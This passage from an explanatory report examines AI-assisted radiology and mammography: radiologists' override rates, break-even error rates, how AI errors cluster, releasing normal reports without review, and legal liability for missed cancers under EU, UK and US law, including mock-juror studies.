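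Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive results in the first year and only 12% by the second. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, which would lower the wrong override rate, or they may have become less critical, which would lower the catch rate. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't tell which, because they had no independent diagnosis for each scan. Even after years of use, some radiologists rejected half of the positive results and others almost none, so a single break-even rate may not suit everyone in a department.

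Follow-up scans provide only weak evidence of whether the radiologist or the AI was right. Some patients were scanned again within 30 days after a radiologist had diagnosed a clot despite a negative AI result. In 54% of them, both the radiologist and the AI considered the later scan clear. The original diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot. Death rates hardly changed after the AI was introduced.

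### When one error does more harm than another

The break-even formula counts every error equally, but a missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary recall. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters. The study used past mammograms from 50,000 women in the UK and replaced the second human reader with an AI that drew boxes around suspicious areas. Pairs of readers then settled the cases that needed arbitration.

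The pairs overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false recalls (74%), but also 93 correct recalls. If all errors count equally, the review was clearly worthwhile. However, it prevented about 25 false recalls for each cancer it dismissed, so anyone who considers a missed cancer more than 25 times as bad as a false recall should prefer the AI's decisions in these cases.

That ratio may overstate the harm from review. Only 13 of the 93 cancers had been found at the original screening, and the others were found up to about three years later. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of the women. The AI had marked only the cancer in 24 of them, the cancer and other places in 20, and one cancer but not another in four. In the remaining 36, every box the AI drew was in the wrong place. Readers who looked inside those boxes, as developers intend, could correctly find nothing and still dismiss a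 woman with cancer. If further tests would have found only the 48 cancers in women with at least one correct box, the ratio would be about 48 false recalls prevented for each cancer dismissed.

### What the reader knows and the model may not

Radiologists often know things that don't appear in the current image. In AI-STREAM, they could compare each mammogram with earlier ones, which the AI could not do. Chang and colleagues think this gave radiologists using AI an advantage over the AI alone. It probably helped them avoid false recalls, because a shadow that has not changed for years is less worrying than a new one.

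But earlier images can also mislead readers. Among women in the UK study whose recall the readers wrongly overruled, 75% had earlier mammograms, compared with about half of all women sent to arbitration with AI. Readers said the earlier images had affected their decision in about two thirds of those cases. Warren and colleagues suggest that some readers dismissed a cancer because the area looked unchanged, or because they knew the AI had not seen the earlier images.

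In Khosravi and Huo's results, the patient's history made only a small difference compared with the uncertainty. In one chest X-ray design, clinicians with AI fell short of the AI by 0.018 without the history and 0.014 with it. In another, they fell short by 0.025 without it and 0.016 with it. History could matter more to a radiologist writing a full impression than to one estimating the probability of listed findings.

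Any such advantage may shrink as AI systems receive the same information. Harrison.ai's drafting system already uses earlier images and the patient's history. *CONTEXT-PCa* (Huang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) is a planned study of what clinical context adds to AI for detecting prostate cancer on MRI.

### The same error in many patients

Average error rates also don't show how errors cluster. Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 X-rays a year. Its radiologists make 200 errors every year, each for a different reason. An AI makes 100 errors a year in nine years out of ten, but 1,100 in the year when a new scanner produces images it handles badly. The AI also averages 200 errors a year, but in the bad year it may fail repeatedly on the same kind of patient, perhaps at every hospital with that scanner.

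The evaluation of Google's mammography AI in the UK found this kind of clustering. The AI recalled 6.3% of women on images from an older model of mammography machine and 10.9% on images from a newer model by the same manufacturer. In the live trial described in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, it initially recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. New thresholds lowered the AI's rates to 6.7% and 10%.

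This was a silent trial, so the recalls didn't affect any woman's care. In clinical use, radiologists would soon have noticed so many false alarms. They would have had more trouble noticing a repeated omission, because nothing would appear on the screen. But one correction to a model can fix an error everywhere the model is used, while hundreds of radiologists would have to change their habits separately.

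Because the AI's errors cluster, its error rate may rise above break-even without warning. This strengthens the case for some human review even when the average rate is below break-even. Review protects against these rises only if radiologists keep looking at the images independently, because those who have learned to accept nearly every AI report will repeat its errors.

### Normal images and abnormal findings

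Certified autonomous systems release only normal examinations, while marked regions are used for abnormal findings. A department could therefore use both, and the break-even condition has a different result for each.

Human review should make full draft reports from current models more accurate. Even the best chest X-ray model in Corbière and colleagues' comparison averaged about two significant errors per report, so most of its drafts probably contain at least one, a share far above either break-even rate.

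For mammograms that software classes as normal, releasing the report without human review leads to fewer total errors. The PRAIM figures from Eisemann and colleagues imply that radiologists recalled about 65 women without cancer for each cancer they found in this group. Before counting the radiologists' time, their review reduced total harm only if a missed cancer is at least about 65 times as bad as a false recall. Many people might accept that many false recalls to find one cancer, since a recall usually means more images and some anxiety, while a missed cancer can be fatal.

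A report of "normal" also gives a reviewer no box to check. In the UK study, there was no box for 93% of the women without cancer and 72% of those whose cancer appeared between screenings or at the next one. These shares imply that doctors found cancer within 39 months in about one in 147 women without a box, compared with one in 63 of all the women. The absence of a box therefore makes cancer less likely but is far from proof that there is none. It also tells a reviewer nothing beyond the AI's result, because the software classifies an examination as normal exactly when no box scores above the threshold.

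Developers could instead mark the regions that support each negative statement, such as the edges of the lungs for "no pneumothorax". This would show radiologists where to look, but a normal chest X-ray report contains many such statements, and checking them all would mean reading most of the image.

The best evidence for releasing a normal report without review is how often the software has called similar images from other patients normal when the patient had the disease. A programme needs this data for the same equipment and threshold, with follow-up long enough for missed disease to appear. If researchers follow n released examinations and find no missed cancers, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. To show that the software misses fewer than one cancer in 5,000 released mammograms, they would need about 15,000 without a miss, and more if they found any.

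## Who is responsible when a report is wrong

Every way of reading mammograms misses some cancers, and a patient whose cancer goes unreported may seek compensation. Suppose a 58-year-old woman's screening mammogram shows a small cancer in her left breast, but she is told the result is normal. This could happen in two ways. An AI might draft a report that leaves out the cancer and draw a box around a harmless cyst in the right breast, and a radiologist might check the cyst and sign. Or software might classify the mammogram as normal and release the report without a radiologist seeing the image. Either way, she finds a lump 18 months later, and the cancer has spread to her lymph nodes.

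Courts have decided few cases about AI in healthcare. NHS guidance on AI dictation tools, quoted by Pulse Today, describes liability for AI products as "complex and largely uncharted". Predicting how a court would treat the woman's claim therefore relies partly on general rules.

### Negligence and product liability

In a negligence claim, the woman would have to prove that someone responsible for her care fell below the standard the law expects, and that this harmed her. A product liability claim is mainly against the manufacturer. In the EU and the UK, she would have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect harmed her, but not that anyone was careless. US law varies by state, but for a faulty design, many states expect the patient to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer.

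A missed cancer doesn't by itself prove a claim against the radiologist or the software maker, because careful radiologists miss cancers and so does software that works as its maker described. The patient would also have to show what earlier treatment would have changed, since the cancer was already there. A claim can fail on this point even when the error is obvious. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the UK's highest court rejected the claim of a man whose chance of long-term survival fell from 42% to 25% after a doctor failed to refer him. He would probably not have survived long term even with a prompt referral. Some US states compensate patients for the lost chance itself.

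| | A radiologist signed the draft | No radiologist saw the mammogram |
|---|---|---|
| Whom she can sue for negligence | The radiologist, or the practice, hospital or NHS trust | The hospital or screening provider |
| What she must prove | A competent radiologist would have reported the cancer, and earlier treatment would have helped | The provider chose, set up or monitored the software carelessly, this led to the miss, and earlier treatment would have helped |
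| Whom she can sue over the product | The manufacturer | The manufacturer |
| Main difficulty with the product claim | The manufacturer will argue that the radiologist should have caught the error | The software may have performed exactly as declared |

### If a radiologist signed the draft

In the United States, the radiologist is the obvious defendant. Expert witnesses would disagree about whether a reasonably careful colleague would have reported the cancer. The AI's omission does not in itself excuse the radiologist, whose job was to read the whole mammogram and not just the region the AI marked.

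The signature also makes it harder to sue the manufacturer, which would point out that it sells drafts for radiologists to check. US courts often accept that the maker of a medical product fulfils its duty to warn by warning the doctor. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor quoted by Medical Brief, lists further obstacles. Patients may struggle to find out how the AI works, propose a better design or prove that the AI caused the poor outcome. The hospital and the manufacturer may blame each other, or may already have shifted the liability by contract.

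An NHS patient would normally sue the trust that employs the radiologist. English courts would apply the Bolam test, under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of colleagues would have accepted what the doctor did and their view withstands logical scrutiny. That test still applies when clinicians use AI, according to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a law firm's commentary on a statement by a group of legal experts. NHS Resolution, which handles claims against NHS trusts in England, confirms its schemes cover care involving AI. The radiologist would therefore not normally pay compensation personally, but the employer or the professional regulator could still investigate.

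A product claim would be harder in the UK. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 was written for physical goods, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers software supplied on its own. NHS Resolution also warns that current product liability law may not cover delayed harm, which could affect patients whose cancers are discovered long after the scan.

Each EU country has its own negligence law, and some make it easier for patients to prove their case. In Germany, if a court finds a gross treatment error that could have caused the harm, the court presumes that the error did. The European Commission proposed a directive to make negligence claims involving AI easier across the EU, but withdrew it in 2025.

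### If no radiologist saw the image

If software released the report alone, a court has no radiologist's reading to judge. The woman could still sue the screening provider over how it used the software. She would have a good case if the provider had used it for patients its certificate doesn't cover, which for Vara's product include women with symptoms. The same is true if the provider had ignored a monitoring alert or kept an old threshold after changing its mammography machines.

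If the provider did everything properly, the patient might have no claim. The PRAIM figures imply that releasing reports unread would miss about one detectable cancer for every 5,800 reports released. If the manufacturer had declared that rate and the certifying body had accepted it, a court might regard her cancer as one of the expected misses rather than as evidence of a defect. She would then get no compensation, even if almost any radiologist would have seen the cancer. A court could avoid this by holding the software to the standard of a competent radiologist reading the same mammogram, but no settled rule requires it to.

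In the UK, Clyde & Co expect NHS trusts to have a "non-delegable" duty of care when they use AI, which means a trust stays responsible even if it hands the work to someone else. This would make it clearer whom the woman should sue, but she would still have to prove that her care was negligent, and it is unclear what counts as negligence when software did the reading.

A manufacturer is more exposed to a patient's claim when no radiologist saw the image, because it can't blame a reviewer for missing the error. Manufacturers of autonomous systems could agree by contract to cover hospitals for such claims. A screening programme could also compensate patients without requiring proof of fault. If releasing reports without a radiologist reading the images missed 10 more cancers per 100,000 women, as in the PRAIM calculation, a charge of €10 per woman would raise €100,000 for each additional missed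 cancer. A programme that accepts a known number of extra misses to save radiologists' time has good reason to compensate the women whose cancers are missed.

### The new European rules

The EU is about to make claims against manufacturers easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software and AI. Several of its rules would help the woman:

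- If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her harm, is likely.
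- The manufacturer can't reduce what it owes her on the ground that someone else also contributed to the harm.

The directive's rule on harm that someone else helped cause matters most if a radiologist signed the draft. If a patient proved that a software defect contributed to her harm, she could claim the full amount from the manufacturer, even if the radiologist was also careless. The manufacturer could then try to recover a share from the hospital under national law. To prove the defect, the patient would have to persuade the court that the software was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and the directive doesn't define an acceptable miss rate.

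Software on the market by 9 December stays under the 1985 directive, unless a later change is substantial enough to make it a new product. The old rules will therefore apply to some AI reports for years. The UK has left the EU and does not have to adopt the new rules.

The EU AI Act regulates how companies design AI systems and how hospitals use them. An AI system is high-risk under the Act if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment, as Class IIb devices do. The manufacturer must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to interpret and override its output and stop the system. They should also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions specifically. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

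These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. The Act as adopted applies them from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until as late as August 2028.

The Act requires oversight to fit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, but it doesn't require a person to check every output. A manufacturer could therefore argue that monitoring is sufficient for mammograms that are very likely to be normal. The argument would be weaker for full draft reports, which contain far more errors. Once the duties apply, they could also affect compensation. If a drafting tool's display encouraged radiologists to accept its output uncritically, a patient might argue that the tool breached the oversight requirements and that the court should therefore presume a defect. No court has yet decided such a claim.

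### What US and UK authorities allow

In the United States, software that analyses medical images is a medical device, so a company needs FDA authorisation to market a system that drafts reports from images. Harrison.ai received the FDA's Breakthrough designation for its drafting system in 2026, which gives the company priority review and closer contact with the agency but does not authorise it to market the system. The designation would be poor evidence in court that the software was safe.

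Outside radiology, the FDA has allowed software to make a diagnosis on its own, starting in 2018 with a system for diabetic eye disease. Its clearances for radiology AI have generally assumed that a clinician also reads the image. A US hospital that used such a product to release reports no clinician had read would exceed the product's intended use, which would help a patient prove negligence.

The type of authorisation also affects whether the manufacturer can be sued. Under *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), federal law blocks most state-law claims over the design of devices that went through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. Most radiology AI reaches the market by an easier route, which generally leaves the manufacturer open to such claims.

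Radiologists keep medicolegal responsibility for interpreting images whether or not they use AI, according to the consultation draft of the UK Royal College of Radiologists' *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*. In the draft, the College also expects radiologists to verify reports written by language models. The final version came out in October 2026 and replaced the 2021 edition, according to Latest Health News (2026), an NHS library bulletin. The College's guidance is not law, but expert witnesses could cite it as evidence of good practice.

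UK radiation regulations also require a recorded clinical evaluation of each X-ray exposure. A report that no qualified person has read is hard to reconcile with this requirement, so the rules might have to change before a UK provider could release one. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, set up by the UK's medical device regulator, has recommended authorising new AI models in stages. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* compares this to learner drivers' plates.

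### How mock jurors judge a radiologist who disagreed with AI

In the United States, a jury may decide whether the radiologist was negligent. Michael Bernstein, who also led the 2023 experiment with kept and deleted AI results, and four colleagues asked 1,334 adults to act as jurors in a 2025 study. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the two invented cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in the brain of a stroke patient. In the other, a radiologist missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, and the patient died after delayed treatment. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about the AI. The results for the brain bleed were:

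| What participants learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50.0% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned its false omission rate | about a third |

The radiologist made the same mistake every time, but a correct AI warning raised the share of people who blamed the radiologist by about 17 percentage points. The AI's agreement gave the radiologist little or no protection from blame. The share was six points lower when the AI agreed, but that difference could easily be chance because each group had at most about 270 people.

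Participants who learned the AI's false omission rate, the share of its negative results that are wrong, were much less likely to blame a radiologist who had agreed with the AI. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic and have more sympathy for the radiologist once they know that AI makes errors.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a follow-up experiment in which 282 people judged a similar brain-bleed case where the AI was right and the radiologist was wrong. When the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (about 75%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it first without AI and then again with it, 74 of 140 (53%) did.

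The difference is about 22 percentage points, with a margin of error of 11 points. Participants were about 41% more likely to side with the patient after a single reading, somewhat less than the "almost 50%" reported in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. The 53% is close to the 56% in the earlier experiment for a radiologist who had no AI. An independent first reading may therefore remove most of the extra blame for disagreeing with a correct AI, though the comparison is between two separate groups of people.

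The experiment can't show why the second reading helped, because the radiologist who read twice both spent more effort and formed an opinion before seeing the AI's result. A test with two readings after the AI's result would separate these explanations. This matters for draft reports because, if the independent opinion is what helped, rereading the image with the draft already open would give the radiologist little protection.

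Draft reports usually put the AI's answer first, as in the single-reading condition. The Royal College's draft guidance sets a standard that the AI's analysis is ready before the human reader starts, but it advises hiding the AI's output from trainees until they have formed their own interpretation. The juror results are a reason for qualified radiologists to do the same, even though it takes longer.

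These experiments probably exaggerate how predictable juries are. Participants read a short description, heard no expert witnesses and did not discuss the case with other jurors. AJMC (2026) notes that the follow-up can't predict real outcomes, and that nobody knows whether a double reading reduces blame when the AI also missed the abnormality. This applies to the woman's case, because the draft left out her cancer. The results are also less relevant to Europe, where judges normally decide medical negligence claims.

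Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes an older experiment consistent with this, in which potential jurors among 2,000 US adults looked fairly favourably on doctors who used AI in precision medicine. If following the AI seems safer than overruling it, radiologists have a legal incentive to order tests they think unnecessary. Grayson Baird, who worked on both of the newer experiments, warns that the follow-up then causes patients anxiety and discomfort, and everyone shares the cost.

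### Stored boxes and viewing paths as evidence

*Radiologist burnout* notes that some hospitals keep AI findings permanently in the image archive. No reported case appears to have depended on a stored box or viewing path, so how courts would treat them must be inferred from the juror experiments and ordinary rules of evidence.

A stored box is most damaging to a radiologist if it surrounds a cancer that the radiologist missed. The patient's lawyer could show the jury the exact place the AI had marked, along with the signed report in which the radiologist called it normal. In the juror experiment, just telling jurors that the AI had flagged the bleed increased the blame on the radiologist. Showing them the marked image might well increase it further.

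Such a picture is misleading unless the jury also knows how often the AI raises false alarms. In the UK screening study by Warren and colleagues, readers who overruled one of the AI's recalls were right about 96% of the time, but only the 4% they got wrong could lead to a lawsuit over a missed cancer. A radiologist's lawyer would want the jury to see both figures. The Royal College's draft guidance would help, because the College asks AI suppliers to send a declaration with each examination, listing the abnormalities the software looked for and its sensitivity and specificity for each.

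In the woman's case, the stored box surrounds the cyst and nothing marks the cancer. This could help the radiologist by showing that the AI missed the cancer too, but her lawyer could argue that the radiologist checked the box and stopped looking. The box doesn't show whether the radiologist looked further, so a record of the radiologist's own work would be better evidence. This could be findings saved before the draft appeared, or a log showing that the radiologist enlarged the left breast. The same log could harm the radiologist if it showed that they signed the report after five seconds.

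A viewing path is even easier to misinterpret in court. The model generates it, not the radiologist's eye movements, so it can't prove that the radiologist examined anything. Suppose the path crossed the left breast but the model reported no finding there. The radiologist might argue that the display implied the area was clear, while the woman's lawyer might argue that it had directed the radiologist to the right place. In a claim against the manufacturer, the path would also be weak evidence of why the software failed, because it may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

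How a hospital stores the AI's box affects what the hospital can prove. The College's draft describes two main options. One is a "secondary capture", a copy of the image with the box permanently drawn on it. The other is to use a format that keeps the box as a separate layer, which the reader can switch on and off. A layer is better for independent reading, but the stored file shows only what the AI produced. To show whether the radiologist had the box on the screen, the hospital would also need a log of when the reader switched the layer on. It should also keep the software version and threshold, since an update could make the original result impossible to reproduce.

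Hospitals may be tempted to delete AI results so that nobody can use them in court. In Bernstein's 2023 experiment, radiologists who expected deletion ordered fewer unneeded scans. The American College of Radiology advises against storing AI output before a qualified user has reviewed it, which keeps unchecked findings out of the record. But deletion also destroys evidence that could show the software was at fault or that the radiologist had good reason to disagree. The EU AI Act requires a high-risk system's automatic logs to be kept for at least six months, or longer if other law or the system's purpose calls for it, but the woman's cancer surfaced after 18 months. A screening programme should therefore keep its logs at least until the next round of screening and the time limits for legal claims have passed.

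### Blame for errors that reviewers can't realistically catch

Many doctors object that signing a report makes them answerable for the software's errors without giving them a realistic chance to find those errors. Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors against claims, uses the term "liability sink" for a clinician who takes the blame when AI goes wrong. In September 2026, it welcomed the UK commission's view that professionals should not be accountable for risks they can't realistically manage, but was disappointed that the commission made no specific recommendations on updating product liability law. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) reports that the government has since accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations. AI products will therefore be monitored more, but doctors won't yet have a clearer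 right to pass the blame to a manufacturer.

The research on automation bias supports the objection. Many physicians missed a pneumothorax after the AI suggested pneumonia. If one of them had done so in a hospital, a court could have held that doctor responsible for a mistake that most colleagues also made.

The law requires reasonable care, not perfection. Under the Bolam test, a radiologist could defend a miss by showing that responsible colleagues would have missed the cancer too. This can be harder in practice because expert witnesses usually know that the patient had cancer, which makes it much easier to see on the image. They may also look at the image without the draft that influenced the radiologist.

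Lawyers could test this more fairly by mixing the woman's mammogram with many others, giving a group of radiologists the same drafts and boxes under normal time pressure, and counting how many report the cancer. If 18 of 20 did, the radiologist would have a weak defence. If only four did, most of the responsibility would seem to lie with the software or with the hospital that set up the review. The court would still have to decide whether what most radiologists do with a draft is careful enough, because a whole profession can become careless in the same way.

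A second reply is that human review is of little use unless reviewers have a reason to keep looking. If signing a draft carried no responsibility, a busy radiologist could approve every one. This justifies holding radiologists responsible for omissions that a careful independent reading would have caught, but not holding them solely responsible when the hospital allows too little time for such a reading or the manufacturer's display draws attention away from the cancer. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% of radiologists expected the radiologist to carry the legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

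Developers' safety claims may eventually shift some of the responsibility to them. Under the revised EU directive, a court judging whether a product is defective considers how its maker presented it. A company that advertises boxes as a quick and safe way to check a report gives hospitals a reason to schedule less time for checking each report. If the boxes then caused radiologists to miss unmarked cancers, a patient could cite the advertising as evidence that the product was less safe than its maker had led people to expect.
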